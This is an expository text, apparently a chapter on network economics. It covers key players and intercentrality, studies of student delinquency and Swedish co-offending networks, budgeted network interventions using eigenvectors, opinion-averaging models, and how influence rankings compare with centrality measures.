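The series has a finite sum only if the discount shrinks the weight of long walks faster than their number grows. In the six-node example, each extra step multiplies the number of walks by about 2.41, so the discount must be below 1/2.41, or about 0.41. In general, this growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of G, written μ, and the condition is aμ < 1. When it holds, Ballester and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one stable outcome, in which everyone exerts some effort.

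With a discount of 1/2, the six-node example fails the condition. If every node starts at an effort of 1 and repeatedly responds to its neighbours, effort rises to 2 at the outer nodes and 2.5 at the bridge nodes, then to 3.25 and 4.25, and keeps growing without limit. The equations still have a solution, but it assigns −4 to the outer nodes and −6 to the bridge nodes. Effort cannot be negative, so the simple game has no stable outcome. People have limited time, so these payoffs cannot describe behaviour well in a network that fails the condition.

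### Intercentrality

Removing a player takes away her own effort and also lowers the effort of the players connected to her. If node 3 leaves the six-node network, nodes 1 and 2 form an isolated pair with an effort of 4/3 each, and the nodes of the other triangle drop to 2 each. The total falls by about 6.19, from 104/7 to 26/3. Node 3's own effort accounts for 2.86 of this, and the other five nodes' lower effort accounts for 3.33. Removing node 1 lowers the total by only 4.31, so the bridge nodes are the key players.

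Nobody has to solve the game again for each removal. Let mᵢⱼ be the discounted number of walks from i to j. The fall in total centrality when player i leaves is her intercentrality,

cᵢ = bᵢ²/mᵢᵢ.

Total centrality counts all the walks in the network, and removing player i destroys every walk that visits her, wherever it starts. Each of these walks splits into two parts at its first visit to i:

- The second part can be any walk that starts at i. The discounted number of these is bᵢ.
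- The first part arrives at i for the first time at its last step. All walks that end at i have a discounted number of bᵢ too, because links run both ways, but these include walks that have already visited i. Any walk ending at i is a first arrival followed by a round trip from i to i, so dividing by mᵢᵢ leaves only the first arrivals.

Multiplying bᵢ by bᵢ/mᵢᵢ gives the formula. For node 3, b₃ is 20/7 and m₃₃ is 120/91, which gives the same 6.19 as before. If influence can run one way, the number of walks that start at i may differ from the number that end at i, so the formula multiplies the two numbers and divides by mᵢᵢ.

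The factor bᵢ/mᵢᵢ is the amount by which total effort falls for each unit of effort taken from player i. Intercentrality is this factor multiplied by the effort the player was exerting. Ballester and colleagues point out that removing a player is a special case of holding the player's effort at a fixed level, just as earlier sections held nodes at +1. In the six-node example, each unit of effort a planner takes from node 3 lowers the total by 13/6, or about 2.17, while a unit taken from node 1 lowers it by 1.88.

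The most active person is not always the key player. Suppose node 1's private return rises to 2 while everyone else's stays at 1. Node 1's effort rises to about 3.50, the highest in the network, and node 3's rises to 3.30. But removing node 3 lowers total effort by 7.14, while removing node 1 lowers it by only 6.59.

### Eleven players and the key group

The most active player can also differ from the key player when everyone has the same private return. In an example from Ballester and colleagues, ten players form two groups of five, with every player linked to everyone else in their group. Player 1 belongs to neither group but is linked to two players in each. Player 2 is one of those four and has five links, one more than player 1.

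| Player | Centrality, discount 0.1 | Intercentrality, discount 0.1 | Centrality, discount 0.2 | Intercentrality, discount 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Player 2 and the other three contacts | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| The remaining six | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

Player 2 and the other contacts are the most central at both discounts. At 0.1 they are also the key players, because long walks count for little and they have the most links. At 0.2, which is close to the limit for this network, the key player is player 1, because long walks matter much more and every walk between the two groups passes through player 1. Removing player 1 lowers everyone else's centrality to 5 and the total from 91.67 to 50. A planner therefore needs to know how strongly people respond to each other, as well as who is linked to whom.

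If the planner can remove two players at a discount of 0.2, picking them one at a time gives a poor result. This method removes player 1 first. The other ten are then interchangeable, so removing any one of them, such as player 2, leaves a total of 35. The best pair is player 2 and player 7, who is a contact of player 1 in the other group. Removing them leaves a total of 24.4, even though player 1 stays. The one-at-a-time method does worse because it leaves one group of five untouched, and that group alone has a total of 25.

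The best set of a given size is called the key group. Temurshoev (2008), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Group*, extended intercentrality to sets of any size. For two players in a network where links run both ways, the fall in total centrality is

(mⱼⱼbᵢ² + mᵢᵢbⱼ² − 2mᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ)/(mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ − mᵢⱼ²).

If no walk joins the two players, mᵢⱼ is zero and this is the sum of their intercentralities. Otherwise it is smaller, because some walks visit both players and removing either player destroys those walks. In an example of a terrorist network, Temurshoev finds that the members of a key group tend to have different contacts from one another.

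In the six-node example, removing both bridge nodes, 3 and 4, lowers the total by 9.52. Removing nodes 3 and 6 lowers it by the same amount, because either choice leaves two separate pairs. In the linear threshold model, however, {3, 6} was strictly better than {3, 4} as a seed set.

Finding the key group is NP-hard, but the fall in total centrality from removing a group is submodular, because a walk that visits several members of the group counts only once. The greedy algorithm is therefore also guaranteed to achieve at least 75% of the best possible fall when choosing two players. In the 11-player example, picking one player at a time achieves 84% of the best possible fall.

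### Delinquent students

To find the key player in a real network, researchers have to estimate how strongly people respond to their neighbours. In *Who is the Key Player?*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this for 173 students at an American school, using a national survey from 1994–95. Students named up to five male and five female friends, and reported how often in the past year they had smoked, drunk alcohol, skipped school, lied to their parents and so on. A student's delinquency score is the average of these answers, on a scale from 0 (never) to 6 (nearly every day).

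Friends affect each other at the same time, so a simple comparison of their behaviour cannot separate cause from effect. A common solution uses the backgrounds of friends' friends, on the assumption that these affect a student only through her friends. This assumption fails if a trait missing from the data, such as a taste for risk, affects both whom students befriend and how they behave. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted friendships from grade, age, gender and race alone, and used the backgrounds of these predicted friends. The predictions were poor, so the researchers added another statistical condition to make the estimate more precise.

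They found that a one-point rise in one friend's delinquency raises a student's own by about 0.086 points. The standard error is 0.043, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. The common solution gave a slightly negative effect.

Lee and colleagues then simulated the removal of each student in turn:

| Student removed | Fall in total delinquency |
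|---|---|
| Key player | 7.41% |
| Most delinquent student | 1.48% |
| Random student, on average | 1.30% |

The ranking of students by the effect of their removal had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking by delinquency. Its correlation was 0.36 with betweenness, the highest for any centrality measure tested, and 0.28 with the number of friends a student named.

The gap between the key player and the most delinquent student may be partly an artefact of the simulation, which uses the delinquency that the model predicts from students' backgrounds and friendships rather than what they reported. It therefore greatly understates the delinquency of a student who misbehaves far more than the model predicts. The key player's identity also depends on the uncertain estimate of peer influence. When the researchers picked the key player using the estimate from the common solution, removing that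 student lowered delinquency by 4.36% instead of 7.41%.

### Co-offenders in Sweden

Lindquist and Zenou (2014), in *Key Players in Co-Offending Networks*, ran a larger test using the Swedish police register of suspects. They linked two people if the police suspected them of committing a crime together, and measured each person's activity by convictions. Their data for 2000–2002 cover 15,205 people. About half belonged to one huge network, which the researchers split into smaller communities, giving 1,289 networks in all.

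They estimated a peer effect of 0.17. For a group of people with one co-offender each, this multiplies the effect of any change in the incentive to commit crime by 1/(1 − 0.17), or about 1.2. With three co-offenders each, the multiplier is about 2. In 37 networks, containing 2,147 people, a peer effect this strong violated the eigenvalue condition, so the researchers had to leave these networks out.

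In the remaining networks, the key player was not the most active criminal in 67% of cases, did not have the highest betweenness in 50%, and did not have the highest eigenvector centrality in 34%. The model predicted that removing the key player would cut crime by 38% in a network of average size (62 people), and by 47% in the smallest networks (four people).

Lindquist and Zenou compared the predictions with what happened in 2003–2005. They treated a person as removed if that person appeared as a co-offender in the first period but not in the second. The table shows how much more crime fell, in percentage terms, after the loss of the key player than after the loss of someone else, for networks where the two were different people.

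| Alternative target | Predicted advantage of the key player | Observed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random person | 14% | 6.4% |
| Most active criminal | 13% | 2.4% |
| Highest betweenness | 7% | 7.3% |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | 4% | 17.8% |

The key player did better in every comparison, but only the prediction for betweenness was close. The comparison also has a weakness, because people could disappear from the data by dying, emigrating, going to prison or no longer offending with others. If a gang broke up, its key player would disappear from the data and its crime would fall at the same time, even if neither caused the other.

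*Spillovers in Criminal Networks* (Lindquist, Patacchini and colleagues, 2024), which supersedes this paper, uses deaths instead. It follows 108,018 Swedish offenders from 2010 to 2012, of whom 679 died. It excludes 30 deaths from assault, since a violent conflict could both kill one offender and change how the others behave. Similarity between offenders may explain why they commit similar crimes, but not why one would commit fewer crimes just after the other's fatal accident.

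After a death, the number of offences by the dead person's direct co-offenders fell by 47% relative to its earlier average. It fell by 15% among people two steps away and by 8% among those three steps away. The pattern fits the model, in which influence weakens with each step. Among people who had experienced only one death, however, the effect at three steps was close to zero. Direct co-offenders also committed fewer crimes on their own, so losing a partner for joint crimes does not fully explain the drop.

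The researchers then compared the effects of different people's deaths, counting the dead person's own crimes in the network's total. The death of someone with an above-median number of co-offenders for their network lowered its crime by 3.9 offences a month. The death of someone with above-median activity, or above-median eigenvector centrality, lowered it by about 2.5. This may overstate the advantage of targeting well-connected people, because being well connected was the more exceptional trait. Only 19% of the networks lost someone in that group, compared with 70% for the highly active group.

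Lindquist and colleagues did not test intercentrality. They say a simple count of co-offenders works well because most of the networks are small and indirect effects fade quickly. In the 11-player example, too, the players with the most links are the key players when the discount is lower.

In their own model, removing one offender can also increase another's crime, because offenders judge their chance of conviction partly from what happens to their co-offenders. In one four-person example, the most central offender is also the one most often convicted. His death leaves one partner with no co-offenders, and she commits more crimes because his convictions no longer deter her. In the Swedish data, changes of this kind had a small effect compared with the general fall in crime after a death.

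### When the network re-forms

Intercentrality assumes that everyone else's links stay the same after a removal, but the people left behind may form new ones. In the six-node example, suppose node 3 leaves and node 1 then forms a link with node 4. The remaining network has the same shape as if an outer node had left, so total effort falls by 4.31 instead of 6.19, and removing a bridge node no longer has any advantage over removing an outer one.

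People may not have time to form new links in the short run. To study the long run, Lee and colleagues estimated a model of how the students chose their friends. Students were more likely to name someone who named them, or someone connected to them through a third student, and less likely to add a friend if they already had many. Removing one student would therefore change other friendships, so they removed each student in a simulation, let the remaining friendships change, and repeated this 1,000 times. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking computed with the other friendships fixed.

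That result supports using intercentrality as an approximation, but a high correlation across 173 students does not guarantee that both rankings put the same student first. The friendship model also relies on a single snapshot of the school, assumes that the network had settled, and includes no information about what students do when a friend leaves.

The Swedish deaths provide that kind of evidence. Lindquist and colleagues found that survivors did not fully replace a dead co-offender. The number of co-offenders in the surrounding network fell by 24% on average, even without counting the dead person's own crimes. New partnerships in crime are presumably slow and risky to form, since a stranger may be unreliable or an informer. Replacement could be easier elsewhere, such as in a firm that can advertise a vacancy.

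Some replacement may still occur after a removal. Lindquist and Zenou suggest that new links, and new opportunities for the criminals who remain, could explain why removing the key player had a 2.4% advantage over removing the most active criminal, rather than the 13% their model predicted.

People can also respond by leaving the network themselves. In *Delinquent Networks*, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2010) let each person choose between crime and a job before deciding how much crime to commit. Removing one offender makes crime less rewarding for the others, so some of them may then prefer to work. The best target therefore depends on wages as well as the network, and two cities with identical criminal networks could have different key players if their wages differ.

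## Nudging incentives and opinions: eigenvectors as measures of influence

Removing someone from a network is drastic. An employer or a government can more often make small changes to everyone's incentives at once, for example with bonuses or subsidies. Galeotti and colleagues ask how a planner with a limited budget should divide such nudges across a network.

The model is the effort game from the previous section, in which a person's best response is her private return plus the discount a times her neighbours' total effort. Private returns can now differ between people, and a is negative if efforts are substitutes. A planner can raise or lower each person's private return by yᵢ, as long as Σ yᵢ² stays within a budget C. Because the changes are squared, one large nudge uses more of the budget than several small ones with the same total. In the stable outcome, each person's payoff is half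 the square of her effort xᵢ, so a planner who wants the highest total payoff maximises ½ Σ xᵢ².

### Patterns of nudges

To keep track of how nudges spread, Galeotti and colleagues look for patterns of nudges that the network scales up or down without changing their shape. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the matrix of links, G. An eigenvector is a list of numbers u for which Gu = λu, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If the nudges follow u, the changes in effort are ku for some number k. Putting this into the best response gives k = 1 + aλk, so

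k = 1/(1 − aλ).

If links are equally strong in both directions, any list of nudges is a sum of n such patterns, called principal components. The patterns' costs and payoffs add up, so the planner can consider each pattern separately.

The table gives the patterns for the six-node example, with the amplification k for complements (a = 1/4) and substitutes (a = −1/4).

| Nudges to nodes 1 to 6 | Eigenvalue | k, complements | k, substitutes |
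|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1.41, 1.41, 1, 1 | 2.41 | 2.52 | 0.62 |
| 1, 1, 0.73, −0.73, −1, −1 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 0.70 |
| 1, 1, −1.41, −1.41, 1, 1 | −0.41 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1 | −1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, −2.73, 2.73, −1, −1 | −1.73 | 0.70 | 1.76 |

With complements, the network most amplifies the top pattern, whose entries are the nodes' eigenvector centralities. If an outer node scores 1 and a bridge node scores s, then λ = 1 + s for the outer node and λs = 2 + s for the bridge node, so s = √2. Each bridge node therefore gets a nudge √2 times as large as an outer node's. Because the cost of a nudge grows with the square of its size, half the budget goes to the two bridge nodes and half to the four outer nodes.

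With substitutes, the bottom pattern is best. It encourages node 4, discourages node 3, and nudges each bridge node's outer neighbours in the opposite direction from the bridge node. When node 4 works harder, node 3 works less, which leads node 4 to work harder still. Nudging the two in opposite directions reinforces this process, whereas encouraging both would make their responses partly cancel out.

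The best interventions in the two games are therefore opposite, even though the network is the same. Suppose all private returns start at zero and the budget is 8. With complements, the top pattern produces a total payoff of 25.5 and the bottom one only 1.9. With substitutes, the top pattern produces 1.6 and the bottom one 12.4.

The advice also depends on what the planner wants to maximise. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) shows that a small rise in one person's private return increases total effort in proportion to her Katz-Bonacich centrality. A planner who cares only about total effort should therefore nudge people in proportion to that measure. When a is 1/4, a bridge node's nudge should be 1.25 times an outer node's, and this ratio approaches √2 as a approaches its limit of about 0.41.

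With substitutes, this planner would encourage everyone, but would encourage outer nodes a third more than bridge nodes. Discouraging half the network makes sense only for a planner who maximises total payoff. Payoffs grow with the square of effort, so unequal efforts produce a higher total payoff than equal efforts with the same average. A planner should check that real payoffs have this form before discouraging anyone.

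Galeotti and colleagues find that if the cost of a nudge is proportional to its size, rather than to the square of its size, the whole budget should go to one person, who need not have the highest Katz-Bonacich centrality.

### Budgets and the spectral gap

The best plan usually mixes several patterns, because people's starting incentives matter as well. If the planner increases the amount of a pattern in those incentives by a proportion p, the payoff is proportional to k²(1 + p)² and the cost to p². Balancing the extra payoff against the extra cost gives

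p = k²/(μ − k²),

where μ is the same for every pattern and adjusts so that the plan uses the whole budget. With a small budget, μ is large and p is roughly proportional to k². As the budget grows, μ falls towards the largest k², and the pattern with that k² takes nearly all the money.

For example, suppose efforts are complements, nodes 1, 2 and 3 start with private returns of 1, and the others start at 0. With a tiny budget, node 1 should get a nudge about four times as large as node 5's, because extra incentive is worth more where people already work hard. With a very large budget, the two nudges should be almost equal.

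Galeotti and colleagues call a plan simple if it uses only the most amplified pattern. They prove that the best plan's total payoff is less than 1 + ε times the simple plan's if

C > (2R/ε) × [k₂²/(k₁² − k₂²)]²,

where R is the sum of the squared starting returns, and k₁ and k₂ are the largest and second-largest amplifications. With complements, the required budget is large when the top two eigenvalues are close together, that is, when the spectral gap is small. This happens in networks that nearly split into separate communities.

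In the six-node example with complements and R = 6, a budget of about 110 guarantees that the best plan does less than 10% better than the simple one. If the link between the triangles had a weight of only 0.1, the required budget would be about 25,000. The top two patterns are much the same within each triangle, but one nudges both triangles up while the other nudges them in opposite directions. With such a weak link, the two patterns have nearly the same amplification, so the choice between them depends mostly on where people start.

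With substitutes, the relevant gap is between the two lowest eigenvalues. It is large if one way of dividing the network into two groups, with most links running between them, is clearly the best. Galeotti and colleagues compare two networks that look almost the same. The lowest eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64 in the first network, which is bipartite, and −2.62 and −2.30 in the second. The budget must be much larger in the second network before the simple plan is close to the best one.

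The large-budget result assumes that total payoff rises with the squares of people's efforts. In another example, residents clear snow and benefit when their neighbours do too. Their effort is a sign that the city clears too little, and with enough money the city's best policy is to clear so much that nobody needs to shovel.

A planner may also be able to pay people to strengthen their links. *Network Interventions* (2026) studies a game in which people choose how strongly to connect. It proves that for any plan that subsidises somebody's effort, another plan within the same budget gives higher total welfare, so an optimal plan would spend only on links.

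### Networks known only in part

Not knowing everyone's starting incentives is a fairly minor problem. Galeotti and colleagues show that if the planner chooses a fixed nudge for each person, the best plan is the one for the average starting incentives. Mistakes about the network are more serious because they affect every step of the spillovers.

Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Market Interventions*, consider the operator of a large marketplace who can tax or subsidise sellers but has only noisy estimates of how each product's price affects demand for the others. With n products, random errors in the estimates can produce misleading patterns with eigenvalues on the order of √n. A pattern that involves many complementary products can have a much larger eigenvalue, so the operator can still detect it.

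Those patterns also give the best return. If a pattern's eigenvalue is −9, a dollar of subsidy pays for itself and creates another 90 cents of economic surplus, and this extra amount approaches a dollar as the eigenvalue grows in magnitude. Golub calls this a "remarkable coincidence" because in some related problems the patterns that are easiest to detect have almost no effect on the outcome. The method may fail in markets without such large-scale patterns, and its direct gains go to producers rather than consumers.

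Jeong, Lim and Shin (2025), in *Robust Intervention in Networks*, prepare for the worst case instead. Their planner knows the average strength of each influence and how much it varies, but not whether the deviations from average are correlated. Suppose two nudges affect the same outcome, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of their combined effect is about 1.4 if the deviations are independent and 2 if they are perfectly correlated, and the planner assumes 2. So once the uncertainty about a highly influential person passes a threshold, the planner should move resources to someone less influential but more predictable.

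A planner can also set prices by polling people. In Zhang, Parasnis and Amin's *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026), the planner sets the same prices for everyone without knowing the network or people's private costs. The planner repeatedly picks one person, takes a short walk through that person's neighbourhood, and adjusts the prices based on a local report. On a network of 317,080 researchers linked by co-authorship, this reached nearly optimal welfare with 316 to 1,572 times fewer pairwise exchanges than other distributed methods. The best prices give extra weight to people who absorb a lot of influence rather than those who exert it. But since everyone faces the same prices, the method doesn't identify whom to target.

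### Averaging opinions

Eigenvectors also measure influence over opinions. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the opinions they hear:

x(t + 1) = Mx(t).

Row i of the matrix M contains the weights that person i gives to each person's opinion, and each row adds up to 1. Everyone eventually agrees if each person pays attention to every other, directly or through other people, and the lengths of the network's cycles have no common factor greater than 1. The second condition rules out cases such as two people who copy each other and so swap opinions forever.

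The final opinion depends on shares cᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy cᵀM = cᵀ, which makes c a left eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 1. The weighted average Σ cᵢxᵢ stays the same at every step, because cᵀx(t + 1) = cᵀMx(t) = cᵀx(t). Once everyone agrees, this average equals the shared opinion. The final opinion is therefore Σ cᵢxᵢ(0), and cᵢ is person i's long-run influence.

If everybody weights their neighbours equally, cᵢ = dᵢ/D, where dᵢ is person i's number of links and D is the total for all people. This holds because each neighbour i of person j contributes (dᵢ/D) × (1/dᵢ) = 1/D to person j's share, and person j has dⱼ neighbours, so the share is dⱼ/D.

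In the six-node example, the degrees sum to 14, so each bridge node has an influence of 3/14 and each outer node 2/14. If node 3 starts with an opinion of 1 and every other node with 0, they all end at 3/14, or about 0.21. Node 3 gains influence from having a third link, but gains nothing extra because that link joins the two triangles.

When people weight their neighbours unequally, counting links is not enough to measure their influence. Suppose node 3 stops listening to nodes 1 and 2 and listens only to node 4. Nodes 1 and 2 then have no long-run influence, because nobody else listens to them. The same three nodes still listen to node 3, with the same weights, but its influence falls from 3/14 to 1/8 because two of them no longer influence anyone outside their pair.

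These shares also determine whether a large group can find the truth by averaging. Golub explains that when people start with independent, unbiased guesses, the final opinion approaches the truth as the group grows only if the largest individual share shrinks to zero. In a star where people also give some weight to their own opinions, the hub can keep half of all the influence however many people join, in which case its initial error never averages out.

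### Stubborn people

People may not give up their original opinions so easily. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model so that each person keeps returning to a fixed internal opinion, sᵢ. Christia, Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Equilibrium Computation in Multi-agent Influence Games on Networks*, use a version in which the opinion that person i expresses settles at

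zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σ wⱼᵢzⱼ)/(1 + Σ wⱼᵢ).

People no longer reach full agreement. In the six-node example with all weights at 1, suppose node 3's internal opinion is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Node 3 then expresses 0.375, nodes 1 and 2 about 0.19 each, node 4 0.125, and nodes 5 and 6 about 0.06 each.

These six numbers add up to 1, and would do so whichever node had the internal opinion of 1. If we multiply each equation by its denominator and add them all up, the terms for neighbours cancel, which leaves Σ zᵢ = Σ sᵢ. Every node therefore has the same influence on the average opinion. Bridge nodes have more neighbours, but they give their own internal opinion a weight of only 1/4, compared with 1/3 for outer nodes.

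If everyone instead gives half the weight to their internal opinion and half to their neighbours' average, the bridge nodes regain some of their advantage. Each bridge node has 19% of the influence on the average opinion, and each outer node has 15%. The benefit of having many links therefore depends on whether well-connected people are as stubborn as everyone else.

*Graph structure based Heuristics for Optimal Targeting in Social Networks* (2021) shows that if some people never change their opinions and everyone else keeps averaging, the others' long-run opinions are a combination of the fixed ones. If only one person in the six-node network has a fixed opinion, everyone else eventually adopts it, whether that person is a bridge node or an outer node.

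### Rival persuaders

*Strategic Influence in Social Networks* studies two persuaders with fixed, opposed opinions. Each picks one person to influence, aiming to pull the network's average opinion towards their own. The game has a stable outcome without randomised choices in some networks but not others.

Suppose the persuaders' opinions are 1 and 0, and each target treats a persuader as one more friend. In the six-node example, the average opinion is 0.5 if both persuaders target bridge nodes, whether the same one or different ones. If the persuader with opinion 0 switches to an outer node, the average rises to 0.55 or 0.56, depending on whether that node is in the same triangle as the other persuader's target. Neither persuader therefore gains by switching from a bridge node to an outer node.

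If the persuaders are unequally strong, the game has equilibria only when they randomise their choices. Suppose the persuader with opinion 1 counts as two friends. The average opinion is 0.67 if both target the same bridge node and 0.6 if they target different ones. The stronger persuader wants to target the same node as the weaker one and outweigh it there, while the weaker one wants to target a different node. In equilibrium, each chooses node 3 or node 4 with equal probability.

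Christia and colleagues avoid this chase by letting persuaders divide their budgets among any number of people. The money changes people's internal opinions before the Friedkin-Johnsen process runs. Each extra dollar spent on the same person has less effect than the one before, so persuaders have a reason to spread their money.

Suppose one persuader's gain is always the others' loss, and each persuader's payoff is a convex function of people's final opinions that never falls as those opinions become more favourable to that persuader. Christia and colleagues prove that an equilibrium without randomisation then exists. It is unique if the payoffs are also continuous and strictly increasing, and everyone starts with some support for each persuader. If the payoffs are linear, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. For two persuaders, they computed equilibria on artificial networks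 of up to 10,000 people on a laptop.

In the six-node example with all weights at 1, every node has the same influence on the average opinion. If all six also start with the same opinions, and the persuaders care only about the average, each persuader spreads the budget evenly and ignores the network. When each could pick only one node, equally strong persuaders both chose bridge nodes.

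## How influence rankings compare with centrality measures

In the effort game, a planner can use Katz-Bonacich centrality to identify exactly whose incentives to raise to increase total effort. Most other influence problems take much longer to solve, so a planner who has a map of the network may prefer to rank people by their number of links or their betweenness. These rankings are quick to compute and need no information about weights or thresholds. How well they work depends on the kind of behaviour and on how many people the planner can reach.

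### Overlap, thresholds and signs

Choosing the k nodes with the highest centrality scores ignores overlap in the nodes they influence. In the six-node example, the best pair of seeds in the linear threshold model is a bridge node and an outer node from the other triangle. A measure based only on the pattern of links must give the two bridge nodes equal scores, so it cannot rank the best pair above the other four nodes. Choosing both bridge nodes reduces the spread by only 3% here, but the loss can be far larger in other networks. Suppose a network consists of separate clubs, one with 1,000 people and 50 with 900 each. All the members of a club know one another, and one adopter is enough to convert the whole club. The 50 people with the most links all belong to the largest club, so seeding them reaches 1,000 people. Placing one seed in each of 50 clubs, including the largest, reaches 45,100.

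Centrality measures also ignore thresholds. Suppose Ann has 20 neighbours who each adopt only after two of their own neighbours have, while Ben has two neighbours who each need only one. If none of these neighbours know each other, seeding Ann converts nobody else and seeding Ben converts two people, even though Ann's degree is ten times as high. Counting links is even less reliable when influence can be negative, because neighbours who tend to do the opposite of what Ann does raise her degree as much as the others do.

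### Scores computed from the influence model

A planner can deal with some of these problems by computing each node's score from the influence model. *Interplay between Social Influence and Network Centrality* (Chen and Teng, 2016) compares two such scores. Single-node spread is the expected number of adopters when a node is the only seed. Shapley centrality uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Nodes become seeds one at a time, and a node's score is the amount it adds to the spread, averaged over all possible orders.

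In the six-node example, where each node weights its neighbours equally, a bridge node has a single-node spread of 3.33 and an outer node has 2.58. Their Shapley centralities are 1.15 and 0.925. Shapley centralities always add up to the number of nodes, because all nodes have adopted once the last one is added to the seed set.

The reverse samples that seed-selection algorithms use to estimate spread can also estimate Shapley centrality. Each member of a sample gets an equal share of one point, and a node's estimated score is n times its average points per sample. The shares are equal because any member could have converted the sample's starting node, but only the member that comes first in the random order gets the credit, and each is equally likely to come first. In the earlier table of six samples, node 3 appears in samples of 3, 4, 2 and 4 nodes, so its estimated Shapley centrality is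 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 4/3.

Chen and Teng characterise each score by a list of axioms that no other score satisfies. Neither score depends on how the nodes are named. For both, if a coin toss decides which of two influence processes will operate, a node's score is the average of its scores in the two processes.

Single-node spread is the only score that averages in this way and meets two further conditions. First, a node that influences no other nodes must score 1. Second, if several nodes can influence others only by acting together, each must also score 1, because it has no influence alone.

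Shapley centrality needs five axioms, including the two that both scores share. The third requires the scores to add up to n, and the fourth requires that removing one node without influence not change the score of another such node. The fifth requires a score of r/(r + 1) for a person whom r others can persuade only if all r of them act. The random order gives this score because the person adds nothing only when all r others come earlier, which has probability 1/(r + 1). Chen and Teng justify the score with a bargaining argument, but someone who did not already favour the Shapley value might have chosen another number.

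The table compares the two scores in some simple cases.

| Case | Single-node spread | Shapley centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who influences nobody | 1 | At most 1, and lower if others can easily persuade them |
| Two people who can persuade a third only together | 1 for all three | 7/6 for each of the two, 2/3 for the third |
| A member of a group of ten in which one adopter converts everyone | 10 | 1 |
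| A member of a similar group of three | 3 | 1 |

Chen and Teng warn against using single-node spread when people adopt only after several neighbours have. If two people must act together to persuade a third, single-node spread can't distinguish the two persuaders from the person they persuade.

The two groups show a weakness of both scores. Shapley centrality is the same for all 13 people, because nine others could replace a member of the larger group and only two could replace a member of the smaller one. But a planner with one free sample should give it to somebody in the group of ten. With two samples, the planner should choose one person from each group and reach all 13 people, whereas the top two by single-node spread are both in the larger group and reach only ten.

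This tie is an example of a general result. In the independent cascade model, if each link is equally likely to carry influence in either direction, every node has a Shapley centrality of 1, even the hub of a star. The hub reaches more people than anyone else, but others are more likely to have reached it before its turn, and the two effects cancel. Chen and Teng respond that influence between two people is rarely symmetric in practice. Even so, the score is a poor guide to choosing a single seed, because seeding the hub produces the largest cascade.

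### Where degree does nearly as well

Chen and Teng tested both scores on real networks, using the independent cascade model. The smallest network links 679 data-mining researchers by co-authorship. Chen and Teng set the probabilities of influence in three ways. The first made each link's probability 1 divided by the number of links into the person being influenced. The second used PageRank scores, giving people with high scores more influence on people with low scores than the reverse. The third used a model that estimated the probabilities from the researchers' topics.

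The table shows how many of the ten researchers with the most co-authors were also in the top ten for each score.

| Source of the probabilities | Single-node spread | Shapley centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 10 | 9 |
| PageRank | 8 | 9 |
| Learned from research topics | 5 | 5 |

Philip S. Yu, who had the most co-authors (63), came first on both scores when the probabilities depended on the network's shape, but was not in the top ten on either with the learned probabilities. The first two rows show close agreement partly because degree, or a measure closely related to it, determined the probabilities. Many simulations of influence use such probabilities, which probably makes degree look better than it would with real ones.

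The larger tests gave similar results. Chen and Teng compared the spread of four sets of 50 seeds: the people with the highest Shapley centrality, those with the highest single-node spread, those with the most links, and those chosen by IMM, the reverse-sampling algorithm described earlier. The most-linked people did nearly as well as the others on a co-authorship network of 654,628 people and a blogging network of 4.8 million, with probabilities based on in-degree or PageRank. They did clearly worse than the seeds chosen by either score on Flixster, a film-rating site with 29,357 users in the data, where the probabilities came from records of who rated films after whom. There, the seeds with the highest Shapley centrality had a spread 8.3% larger on average than those with the highest single-node spread.

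In the co-authorship network with PageRank probabilities, single-node spread and Shapley centrality rank people very differently. The person with the highest single-node spread reached about 95,000 people alone, and all 50 of IMM's seeds together reached hardly any more. Thousands of people could set off much the same cascade, so each was easy to replace. The person with the highest Shapley centrality reached 77,000 people and ranked only about 68,000th by single-node spread. Single-node spread is therefore the better ranking for choosing one seed here, but by four seeds, the top people from either ranking reach about the same number.

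Ranking every node can also take longer than choosing a good set of seeds directly. On the blogging network, IMM chose its 50 seeds in 55 seconds, while estimating single-node spread took about four and a half minutes and Shapley centrality more than two hours. In the PageRank case, where individual contributions were small and hard to measure, Shapley centrality took nearly a week. IMM's seeds also had a noticeably larger spread in some tests, so a planner who wants a set of seeds usually has little reason to compute a ranking first.

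Simple scores can still work well if they use good estimates of the link probabilities. For example, the short-walk score that did well in Požar's comparison resembles Katz-Bonacich centrality cut off after three steps. Much of the information that degree lacks may therefore be the strength of the links, which a planner can include without simulating cascades. Degree seems to work better when effects fade quickly, as they did among the Swedish offenders.

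### Rankings when thresholds are fixed

The tests above assume that one adopting neighbour may be enough to persuade someone. Molinero, Riquelme and Serna (2013), in *Power indices of influence games and new centrality measures for social networks*, propose scores for networks in which each person has a fixed threshold. They call a seed set winning if its cascade reaches at least a set quota of people, which lets them apply measures that political scientists use to study voting power.

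One of these, the Banzhaf index, counts the winning seed sets that would stop winning if a given node left, and divides this count by the sum of the counts for all nodes. In the six-node example, suppose that a node adopts once more than half of its neighbours have, and that the quota is all six nodes. Of the 32 winning sets, each outer node is essential to 12 and each bridge node to only four, which gives indices of 0.21 and 0.07. An outer node therefore has three times the power of a bridge node, although the bridge nodes have more links, a higher betweenness and a higher Katz-Bonacich centrality. This is because every winning set needs an outer node from each triangle, but a set can win with neither bridge node.

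If each node instead adopts once at least half of its neighbours have adopted, a set wins whenever it includes a node from each triangle. All six nodes then have the same index, 1/6. The links are the same in both cases, so no score based on links alone could match both rankings.

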